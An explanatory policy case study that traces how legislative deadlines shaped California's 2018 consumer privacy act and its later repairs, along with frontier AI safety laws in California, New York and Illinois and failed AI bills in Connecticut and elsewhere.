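Californians can propose a law directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, spent about $3 million on a privacy initiative, which gathered 625,000 signatures according to IVN's *California Legislature Passes Most Sweeping Privacy Protection in Country* (2018). Its backers could withdraw it only until the state certified it for the ballot on June 28, 2018, 131 days before the election (California Secretary of State, 2018). They promised to withdraw it if the governor signed a substitute bill by then, according to Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*.

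Legislators used a "gut and amend", replacing the text of an inactive bill. Assembly Bill 375, by Assembly member Ed Chau, originally concerned internet providers' use of customer data and had been inactive since September 2017. LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018) shows that the Senate revived and rewrote the bill on June 21 and amended it again on June 25. On June 28 the Senate passed it 36 to 0, the Assembly passed it 73 to 0, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it. The act would take effect only if the backers withdrew the initiative, so neither side had to rely on the other's promise.

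The legislature could waive its own rules but could not move the ballot deadline. An Assembly rule would have delayed the final vote until June 30, two days after that deadline. Members voted 54 to 22 to suspend the rule, then passed the bill with no votes against it. Some of the 22 probably objected to the speed but didn't want to vote against privacy.

### Why companies preferred the bill

A deadline usually helps a bill's opponents, because current law continues if time runs out. This time, if time ran out, the initiative would go to the voters. The day before the legislature voted on the bill, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote in *A Privacy Bomb Is About to Be Dropped on the California Economy* that nobody could improve the initiative's text before the election, and that the legislature would find it extremely difficult to amend afterward. If companies accepted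 the bill, they could try to change it later. Google, Facebook, AT&T and Verizon were reportedly ready to spend $100 million against the initiative, and they might still have lost.

Suppose the initiative would cost companies 100 if it passed, and a campaign against it would cost 10 either way. The bill would cost them 70, but they expect to cut that to 50 through later amendments. They should then accept the bill if they think the initiative has more than a 40% chance of passing, since 40% of 100 plus 10 is 50. With no hope of amendments, the threshold would be 60%. The chance to amend the law later therefore made companies much more willing to settle.

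Mactaggart also had reasons to settle, since a campaign would be expensive and voters might reject the initiative. The bill made some concessions to companies, limiting private lawsuits to certain data breaches and narrowing the definition of selling data. The initiative's definition included sharing data for free if the recipient used it commercially, but the bill's didn't. In an analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 375* (2018), Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote that it was "unclear why this change was made." Vice reported that telecom and technology companies lobbied heavily during the drafting, so one of them may have asked for the change.

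The committee's analysis lists only one opponent, an advocacy group called Media Alliance. A study that relied on such lists would miss the companies' opposition, because the companies had already decided to accept the bill. The bill came from a quick agreement among legislators, privacy advocates, technology firms and Mactaggart, according to CalWatchdog's *Major online privacy bill becomes law after whirlwind week* (2018). Most other businesses had no chance to take part, which was one of the complaints in a January 2019 letter from 41 California privacy lawyers, professionals and professors (Dissent, *41 California Privacy Experts Urge Major Changes*, 2019). The deadline gave Mactaggart leverage over large companies, but it also gave those companies more influence than small ones had.

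### Errors in the enacted text

The signed version, LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018), contains errors that a careful proofreader would have caught.

| Subject | Error |
|---|---|
| Privacy policies | Businesses must publish the "specific pieces" of information they hold about a consumer, instead of telling consumers that they can ask for them |
| Revenue threshold | The attorney general must adjust a figure in section 1798.106, which doesn't exist |
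| Enforcement fund | One section attributes the fund to section 1798.109, which doesn't exist; section 1798.160 creates it |
| Public records | The definition includes government records "if any conditions associated with such information", which is missing words |
| Prices | A business may charge different prices based on the data's value "to the consumer", probably meaning to the business |
| Health privacy | The federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act appears as the "Portability and Availability Act" |

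The references to missing sections look like leftovers from a draft with different numbering, possibly the initiative. A court could probably work out what most of these provisions meant. The privacy-policy error was more serious, because a business that followed it literally would have published its customers' private data.

The Judiciary Committee's staff had pointed out other errors before the vote: two redundant paragraphs, a reference to a provision that didn't exist, and a section that banned charging different prices in one paragraph and allowed it in the next. The legislature enacted all three because it was too late to fix them. Under California's 72-hour rule, any change after June 25 would have pushed the final vote past June 28.

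Legislators enacted mistakes their own staff had already found, which is some of the most direct evidence that a deadline can worsen drafting. Complicated bills tend to pass late and contain more errors, but complexity can't explain why known mistakes stayed in. The price rules are a weaker example because their contradiction may reflect a compromise that negotiators never finished.

The full extent of the damage from the one-week schedule is harder to judge. Goldman's *A First (But Very Incomplete) Crack* lists seven errors and more than 20 ambiguities, including whether the $25 million revenue threshold counts sales worldwide or only in California. But Goldman opposes all state laws on online privacy, and some of the ambiguities, such as what counts as "reasonable" security, are common in laws that legislators had months to write.

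### The repairs of 2018 and 2019

Sixty-four days later, on August 31, legislators passed the first bill to repair the act, Senate Bill (SB) 1121, according to the IAPP (2018), an association of privacy professionals. That was the last day for most votes that year, so the repair was a deadline bill too. It was also another gut and amend, since SB 1121 had been a bill about data breaches in June.

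Brown signed the amending bill on September 23. It deleted the redundant paragraphs and removed the attorney general's power to block consumers' lawsuits, which the committee's staff had also criticized. It delayed the attorney general's enforcement of the act until as late as July 1, 2020, although businesses' duties still began on January 1 of that year. But the IAPP found that the bill resolved only a handful of the dozens of errors and ambiguities. Goldman's *California Amends the Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* notes that the privacy-policy and public-records errors remained.

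The initiative's backers had expected amendments. IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature* (2018) describes amendments as the trade-off that Mactaggart and two friends accepted when they withdrew the initiative. Chau gave the law's flaws as the reason legislators were "cleaning up the law", according to Fox Rothschild's *California Remains at the Center of Data Privacy Debate* (2019).

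In October 2019, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several more amending bills. They fixed the errors about privacy policies, public records and the value of data. They also changed policy by exempting much of the information businesses hold about employees and business contacts from most of the act for a year. Both rounds of amendments came before the act took effect, so the errors mostly caused businesses to waste effort on preparation.

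California amended its privacy act within three months of passing it, but kept the rights to see, delete and stop the sale of personal information. Colorado's legislature left its AI law unchanged for more than a year, but later repealed the law's main duties before they applied. A study that treated a law's first amendment as its failure would count Colorado's law as lasting longer.

### Proposition 24

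Mactaggart then returned to the ballot with Proposition 24, which revised the existing act instead of replacing it. Voters approved the measure on November 3, 2020, and most of its changes took effect in January 2023. *Text of the California Privacy Rights Act*, published by Mactaggart's group, Californians for Consumer Privacy, marks the additions and deletions.

Proposition 24 created a state privacy agency and gave people the right to correct wrong information and limit the use of sensitive information. It also let them stop businesses from sharing their data for targeted advertising, even if no one paid for the data. This restored part of what the 2018 bill had dropped from the initiative's definition of selling.

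Proposition 24 also made the act harder to weaken. The legislature can still amend it by majority vote, but only in ways that further the measure's purposes. Companies had accepted the 2018 bill partly because they could try to change it later, and they had about two years to do so before this limit applied. But they kept one important concession, because Proposition 24 still limited private lawsuits largely to data breaches. Privacy advocates disagreed about how much the measure helped consumers. The American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates opposed it, partly because it let businesses charge people more for protecting their privacy.

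Since then, legislators have added to the act's protections. A staff timeline by Anderson and McCulloh (2026), in *Reducing Friction in the Exercise of Privacy Rights*, includes a 2025 law requiring web browsers to let people send an automatic signal that they don't want their data sold. In September 2026 the governor signed a law that expands the right to delete. The state has also enforced the act, and the timeline lists settlements with companies including Honda and Ford.

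### Rules on automated decisions

The 2018 act contained no rules for automated decisions. Proposition 24 required the new agency to write some, but gave it few details. Zweifel-Keegan calls this part of the privacy law "essentially a placeholder".

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board began work on rules for automated decision-making technology in early 2023 and approved them unanimously on July 24, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *CPPA Board Approves New Rules on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025). The rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (2025). They let people opt out of major AI-based decisions or appeal them, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk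 Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

Businesses that use this technology for significant decisions must comply from January 1, 2027, the same day that Colorado's new AI law takes effect. A separate duty to assess the risks of handling personal data began a year earlier, and businesses must send their first summaries to the California Privacy Protection Agency by April 1, 2028. These dates come from the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

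California's rules probably reach fewer decisions than Colorado's law. Colorado's law almost certainly covers the earlier example of software that ranks 200 job applicants so a manager can interview the top 20. California's rules would probably cover it if nobody looked at the other 180 applications, because the software alone would have rejected them. If the manager read every application and used the ranking as one factor, California's rules probably wouldn't apply. Those rules also cover only businesses that meet the privacy act's thresholds, such as the one for revenue.

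A law written in a week now governs some uses of AI, but its AI rules were not written in a hurry. Their history shows that letting an agency work out the details later is one way to limit the harm from a rushed law. The process was slow, and businesses will not have to follow the rules on automated decisions until more than eight years after the original act passed. The agency, now called CalPrivacy, is still working on other parts of the act and opened public comment on new rules for opt-out signals on December 4, 2026 (CalPrivacy, 2026).

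### What protected the law

The act most likely survived because Mactaggart could go back to voters. The first initiative had cost about $3 million to qualify and promote, and he could clearly spend that much again. If legislators gutted the act, they risked another initiative that they couldn't easily amend. He announced the second one only after the 2019 session had ended, so if the threat restrained legislators that year, they must have anticipated it. He has remained involved, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) lists him as a member of the board that oversees the law.

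But this evidence is circumstantial, and other factors also protected the act. Businesses started spending money on compliance in 2018, because the act would require them to disclose data from the previous 12 months. Many international companies were already preparing for similar duties under Europe's privacy law, which had taken effect that May. Goldman thought the biggest companies avoided suing over the act because a lawsuit would look bad, and that they turned to Congress for a weaker national law instead. Congress didn't pass a law that overrode California's.

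The problems left by haste were also easier to fix in California than in Colorado. Colorado's governor signed a law whose basic duties he still disputed, and better proofreading wouldn't have settled that disagreement. In California, the ballot deadline forced Mactaggart and the large companies to agree on the main terms before the vote, so legislators could later correct a missing word or a wrong section number without reopening the deal.

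Few groups in other states could copy Mactaggart's approach. New York has no citizen initiatives. Colorado does, but its legislature can amend or repeal voter-approved laws as it can any other law, so the threat of a ballot measure would worry companies less there.

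## Case record: frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and the companies that develop them. All three legislatures voted in the last week of a session. California legislators made deep cuts to their bill shortly before the last votes. In New York, the governor and the bill's sponsors rewrote it six months after the legislature passed it. Illinois legislators took most of their text from the other two states.

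### California's first bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training, a way to shut a model down, and an independent auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These details come from *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill.

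The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to the same committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). On August 15 the Assembly's appropriations committee released the bill from its suspense file with amendments, including several requested by Anthropic, a frontier developer. The amendments dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done any harm. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, three days before the cutoff for most votes that year, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, as FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* shows. His deadline to sign or veto it was the next day.

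In his veto message, Newsom objected to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not complain about unclear wording. The August amendments had addressed some of the companies' complaints, but Wiener got the bill through the legislature without an agreement with the governor, as the sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI law had done.

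Newsom then commissioned a report from experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation.

### How SB 53 shrank

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute when the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in 2025, according to Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In July, after the experts had finished, Wiener expanded the bill with rules based on their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

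The bill went through the suspense file too. The Assembly's appropriations committee passed it with amendments on August 29, according to the California State Assembly's *Senate Second Reading File* (2025). On September 5 the Assembly suspended one of its rules, rewrote the bill on the floor and sent it back to the privacy committee, which approved it on September 11. FastDemocracy's history lists the last votes as 59 to 7 in the Assembly on September 12 and 29 to 8 in the Senate on Saturday, September 13. The Senate therefore voted on the bill's main duties only once, on the last day of the session, which legislators had added for their late deal on greenhouse gas permits. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

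The privacy committee's analysis lists what legislators had cut since July, but it doesn't separate the changes made at the suspense file from those made on September 5.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 before the late cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers with over $100 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10^26 operations |
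| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Who could change the law's coverage | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

For a model that used $100 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $10 million for a first violation, ten times the limit in SB 53. The late amendments to SB 53 also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer have to publish their assessments of models they use internally, and instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

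The provisions that remained mostly require disclosure, and they set no standard for how safe a model has to be. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

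The final text was a political compromise built on the experts' report, and the committee attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns. The changes moved the bill away from the experts' advice on two points. Legislators removed the audits, although the experts had stressed independent evaluation. They also raised the revenue threshold fivefold, although the experts had warned against using company size to decide who is covered, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

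Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53. Anthropic supported it, arguing that it would turn practices many developers already followed into legal requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators made further changes. They wanted rules based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, 60 days to correct violations before any fine, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. They had welcomed the September amendments, but legislators didn't amend the bill again, so they got none of these further changes.

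The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, even though the rewritten text had been out for six days, twice the 72 hours that California's constitution requires. Researchers who use official lists of supporters and opponents to study late bills may therefore be looking at opinions of an earlier version.

The rushed rewriting left few visible errors. The official summary of the bill, reproduced by CalMatters, refers to the risk from "internet use" of models instead of "internal use", but the summary has no legal force. The law itself may have a more important gap. All frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and report incidents, but the fines apply only to those with over $500 million in revenue. Legislators may have meant to spare smaller companies, or they may have overlooked the gap when they split developers into two tiers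 in September.

### New York: a vote in June, a deal in December

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Bores originally wanted developers to write a safety plan, have an outsider review it, protect employees who raise concerns, and disclose serious incidents. Legislators removed the outside review and the employee protections before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores said they removed the employee protections because state labor law already covered most of the same conduct.

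The timeline in PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* shows that the sponsors amended the RAISE Act on June 3 and June 9, 2025, and that both chambers passed it on June 12. The Senate vote was 58 to 1. The gap between the last amendment and passage apparently satisfied the constitution's three-day wait, so the sponsors didn't need a message of necessity from Governor Kathy Hochul. Legislators adjourned on June 18 with dozens of other bills unfinished, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* (2025).

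Hochul's leverage came after the legislature passed the bill. Legislators didn't deliver it to her until December 9, 180 days later, and she signed it on December 19. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) had predicted in June that a wave of lobbying would follow the vote, as it had with SB 1047. The sponsors said in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. The sponsors had an interest in saying so, but Meta's and Alphabet's lobbying reports also show spending concentrated on bills like this one.

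The delay also gave Hochul an alternative that hadn't existed in June, California's SB 53. Newsom signed it in September and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the whole RAISE Act with a nearly verbatim copy of the California law. She treated this as her best offer and reportedly threatened a veto. The sponsors could accept a version of her proposal or start again in January.

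They still won some changes, so Hochul probably saw some downside to a veto. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to require a report. Their safety frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle risks, while California requires them to describe only their approach. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

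### What the chapter amendment changed

The two New York columns below compare the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it in June, with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the chapter amendment as Gounardes introduced it in January. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

| | RAISE Act as passed | Chapter amendment | California's SB 53 |
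|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the amendment |
| Harm that counts | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as the amendment |
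| Unsafe models | No deployment if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

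The new threshold matters most for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. Suppose a start-up has spent $200 million on computing to train a frontier model and has $20 million in revenue. Under the June text, every duty in the law would have applied to it. Under the amendment, it has to publish a short report on each model and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework and can't be fined under the main penalty section. The June text also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, and the amendment doesn't mention these.

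The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to fewer events because the amendment also narrowed what counts as an incident. The June text required a report if the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under the amendment, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The new office could restore some of the lost coverage, since it may consider additional reporting requirements.

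Most of the changes to New York's bill were policy concessions, as they were in Colorado, although Hochul's stated objection was partly about drafting. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The criticism had some basis, because the June text never defined an "unreasonable" risk. But the amendment removed the ban instead of defining the term, and it also cut fines by 90%, a change unrelated to specificity.

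Hochul signed the original law on December 19, so its 90-day delay ended on March 19, 2026. Eight days later, she signed the amendment that postponed it. On a literal reading, the June text was in force for those eight days, including the ban on unsafe models and the $30 million fines. This probably had no practical effect, because everyone knew a replacement was coming, but it shows that a correction can arrive late even when the governor and legislative leaders have already agreed on it.

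A simple study of durability would wrongly count this planned replacement as a failure. A study based only on the June vote would record a much stricter New York law than the one developers will have to follow.

### Illinois keeps the audits

Illinois's SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill to amend the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Legislators later replaced its contents with rules for frontier AI. The Senate passed the new version on May 21, 2026, and the General Assembly adopted it on May 29, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). This was two days before the May 31 deadline, in the crowded final week of the session.

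The bill was late and had replaced an unrelated text, but it wasn't contentious. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the House passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker received it on June 26 and signed it on July 6, well within the 60 days Illinois allows.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the Illinois act as largely modeled on the California and New York laws. It uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and also requires safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports. Its maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million match New York's. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a significant new obligation that neither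 other law contains.

Every earlier bill had included audits. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California legislators cut the audits from SB 53 in the last weeks of the 2025 session, and New York legislators removed them from the RAISE Act before passing it. It isn't clear why Illinois kept them. A delayed start can't fully explain it, because Illinois developers have until January 1, 2028, and California legislators cut SB 53's audits even though those would have started two years later than that.

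Two other differences may have helped. The auditor reviews whether a developer follows its own policies, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A company that already has to publish and follow a safety framework in two other states gives up less by letting someone check. Illinois's governor was also more supportive. Newsom and Hochul had both insisted on narrower laws, while Pritzker said at the signing that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Springfield Business Journal, 2026). Legislators who expect the governor to sign their bill have less reason to remove its most disputed part in advance. Lobbying records for SB 315 and successive drafts of the audit section would show whether companies fought the audits and lost or never made them a priority.

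### California's 2026 bills

California also brought back audits, but for companion chatbots, when Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), operators must assess the risks to children and submit to independent compliance audits. The law also requires age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat.

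SB 1119 is one of two laws signed that day that amend SB 243, the companion chatbot law California passed the year before. Legislators added new protections, and nothing in the summary by Tobey and colleagues suggests that the changes were meant to fix mistakes.

Other bills were waiting for Newsom's decision in mid-September:

| Subject | What the bill would do |
|---|---|
| Employment (SB 947) | Ban employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone |
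| Workplace surveillance | Ban most tools that use AI to read employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems |
| Health care (AB 1979) | Bar providers from using AI to perform clinical functions independently when the law requires a licensed professional |
| Clinical decision tools (SB 503) | Require developers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce biased results |
| Therapy (SB 903) | Ban offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots |
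| Advertising (SB 1050) | Require disclosure when an ad prominently features an artificial performer |

SB 947 is a new version of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. The advertising bill resembles a 2025 New York law but also covers audio-only advertisements, which the New York law excludes. Most of these bills regulate particular uses of AI, which is closer to the approach Newsom favored when he vetoed SB 1047. None of the bills in the table would rewrite SB 53, which seems to have had no major amendment in its first year.

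### Whether borrowed text was better drafted

A legislature that copies another state's law gets wording that lawyers, companies and committee staff have already examined. New York's amendment defines catastrophic risk, frontier models and critical safety incidents in almost the same words as California's SB 53, and these passages contain no obvious errors. The amendment's list of AI's benefits even includes wildfire forecasting, which seems to have come from California.

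But New York's amendment as a whole isn't clearly better drafted than the text it replaced. The five-page June version has one obvious error, a provision that names the attorney general twice in the same short list of agencies. The nine-page amendment has at least three obvious errors.

| Subject | Problem in the amendment as introduced | Origin of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | It exempts reports on internal risks made under section 1421, but the duty to make them is in section 1422 | California's text, rearranged |
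| Ownership disclosures | It refers to "such owner", although it hasn't mentioned an owner | New York's addition |
| Fines for not filing a disclosure | They apply to anyone with a "large frontier model", a term the law doesn't define | New York's addition |

The first error probably arose because New York moved that duty from the transparency section, where California's law puts it, to the reporting section without updating the cross-reference. A court would probably still treat the reports as confidential, though a journalist seeking one could argue otherwise. The second and third errors are in a section that requires large developers to file ownership statements, which California's law doesn't have. Its references to an "owner" and to "registration" suggest that someone adapted the section from another statute without changing all the terms.

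The introduced amendment leaves out a point that Hochul and the legislature had agreed on. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul promised in her memorandum that a developer could describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. California's trade groups had raised a similar concern about modified models. The omission may not matter, because nothing in the amendment stops a developer from explaining those limits.

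All three errors are in places where New York changed or added to California's law. That is too few to prove much, but if the pattern is general, the risk is where new text meets borrowed text, and a state that copies a law should check those places first. In Illinois, the obvious place to look would be the audit section.

Copying a law also copies its weaknesses. Like SB 53, New York's amendment gives smaller frontier developers duties but applies its main fines only to large ones. New York may have repeated a California oversight despite having three months to notice it, or it may have adopted a deliberate California policy along with the wording. It is impossible to tell which from the text alone, without a record of how the negotiators discussed the clause.

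The clearest benefit of borrowing is consistency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and argues that they amount to a national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe Illinois's act as part of "an emerging patchwork". These views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can usually satisfy the stricter state and the looser one together. A developer that discovers a critical incident on a Monday morning has until Thursday to tell New York and another 12 days to tell California, and it can send both reports on Thursday. Complying would be harder if the three laws defined an incident differently. New York's and Illinois's laws don't take effect until January 1, 2027, so their wording hasn't been tested in a real dispute.

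## Case record: AI bills that ran out of time or were vetoed, and federal attempts to override state law

The laws described so far, from Colorado, California, New York and Illinois, all passed, so they can't show how deadlines affect bills that fail. It helps to know whether a failed bill ran out of time, lacked the votes or was vetoed. California's SB 1047 is easy to classify because the governor vetoed it. Colorado's failed 2025 revision is fairly easy too, since its sponsor asked a committee to kill it after talks broke down. The proposals below are harder to classify.

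| Proposal | Furthest point it reached | Time left at that point | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024) | The Senate passed it on April 24 | 14 days | A veto threat, with no House vote |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | The Senate passed it on May 14 | 21 days | A veto threat, with no House vote |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Both chambers had passed it by February 20 | 2 days | A veto, with too few votes to override it |
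| California AB 412 (2025) | Legislators put it off in July 2025 | More than a year | Delayed; its outcome in 2026 is unconfirmed |
| Federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | The US House passed it in May, inside a budget bill | About six weeks before the president's target date | A Senate vote to remove it |

A shortage of time doesn't seem to have been enough by itself to stop any of them.

### Connecticut's SB 2

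In 2023, Connecticut easily passed a law on its government's own use of AI, written by James Maroney, a Democratic state senator. His next bill, Senate Bill (SB) 2 of 2024, covered private companies and was nearly identical to Colorado's, with the same duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), a state working group had agreed on other parts of the bill, such as making deepfake pornography a crime, but not on the rules for companies. CBIA is a business lobby that had urged legislators to rework those rules.

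The Senate passed SB 2 by 24 votes to 12, with every Republican opposed. The Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, thought the bill was premature and might drive technology companies away. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024), House Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, had warned Maroney a week before the Senate vote that he probably wouldn't call a House vote unless the bill met the governor's concerns. Not calling a vote would have spared Lamont from openly threatening a veto, which he disliked doing. After the Senate acted, Ritter said the governor's staff would have to say outright, "We would veto the bill."

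Lamont did so on May 7, and Maroney said the same day that the bill wouldn't advance, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024). SB 2 had been on the House calendar since April 25, so the House had nearly two weeks to vote on it before the session closed at midnight on May 8.

The closing date made the threat easier to carry out. Ritter did not have to hold a vote, and without one the bill died at midnight. Lamont never had to veto a bill from his own party, and House Democrats never had to choose between him and Maroney. The threat also left little time to respond. If the House had amended the bill on May 7 to satisfy the governor, the Senate would have had to vote on it again by the following night. Lamont was content with current law, so he lost nothing by waiting, while Maroney would have to start over with a new bill in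 January.

Some Connecticut bills did run out of time that year. In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2024), Ritter said there are "just some bills you can't do because of time" and noted that a sick leave bill had passed in 2024 after coming close in 2023. If SB 2 had failed for lack of time, it should have passed fairly soon after Maroney reintroduced it.

Connecticut's new SB 2 did not pass in 2025, although it had more support and more time than the earlier version. The Senate passed it on May 14, and it reached the House calendar two days later, according to the official history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The House had until the session ended on June 4 but never voted, so time was not the main obstacle.

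Maroney had won over most Republicans by cutting the bill. CT Mirror (2025) reported that a deal removed the reference to algorithmic discrimination and exempted health care. The Senate then passed the bill 32 to 4, shortly before midnight. Gary Winfield, a Democrat who voted for it, said it now had "a glaring hole in it". Maroney told Pluribus News he was disappointed that he hadn't built a big enough coalition for "the important parts of the bill", and that he hoped a stronger Senate vote would help in the House.

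The concession was aimed at someone other than Lamont, whose support Maroney needed. Maroney already had a majority in the Senate. On the day of the vote, Lamont said he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" with Connecticut "probably stricter and broader than most." He again threatened a veto, and Ritter again declined to call the bill for a House vote. Overriding a veto in Connecticut takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate's 32 votes were well above that threshold, but the House never voted, so it is unknown whether it would have reached two-thirds.

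Ritter may also have had doubts. A June 2025 press report reposted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025) attributes to him the remark that Connecticut is a small state and shouldn't try to be the first to regulate AI. The preceding sentence in the report is about Lamont and his economic development commissioner, so the reporter may have meant to quote the governor. If Ritter did say this, the veto threat gave him a convenient reason to do what he already preferred.

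Although SB 2 failed, parts of Maroney's program became law in 2025 through other bills, so a study that recorded only that failure would miss them. According to CT Mirror (2025), the state budget bill included $500,000 for an online AI academy and made it a crime to share synthetic "revenge porn". A privacy bill, SB 1295, let people opt out of having automated systems use their personal data for significant decisions about areas such as housing, insurance and employment.

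### The deal of 2026

Connecticut passed an AI law on its third attempt. According to the bill history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the Senate passed SB 5 on April 21, the House passed the same text on May 1, and Lamont signed it on May 27. The House vote was 131 to 17. House members had been elected to two-year terms in 2024, so this was largely the same House that had left SB 2 on its calendar a year earlier.

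The main change was an agreement between Maroney and Lamont. CT Mirror (2026) reports that Maroney's final amendment included parts of two bills the governor had requested. One set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test new products under state supervision. The other dealt with children's use of social media and AI chatbots. Lamont would therefore have lost some of his own proposals if the AI bill had missed the midnight deadline, which was not the case in 2024 or 2025.

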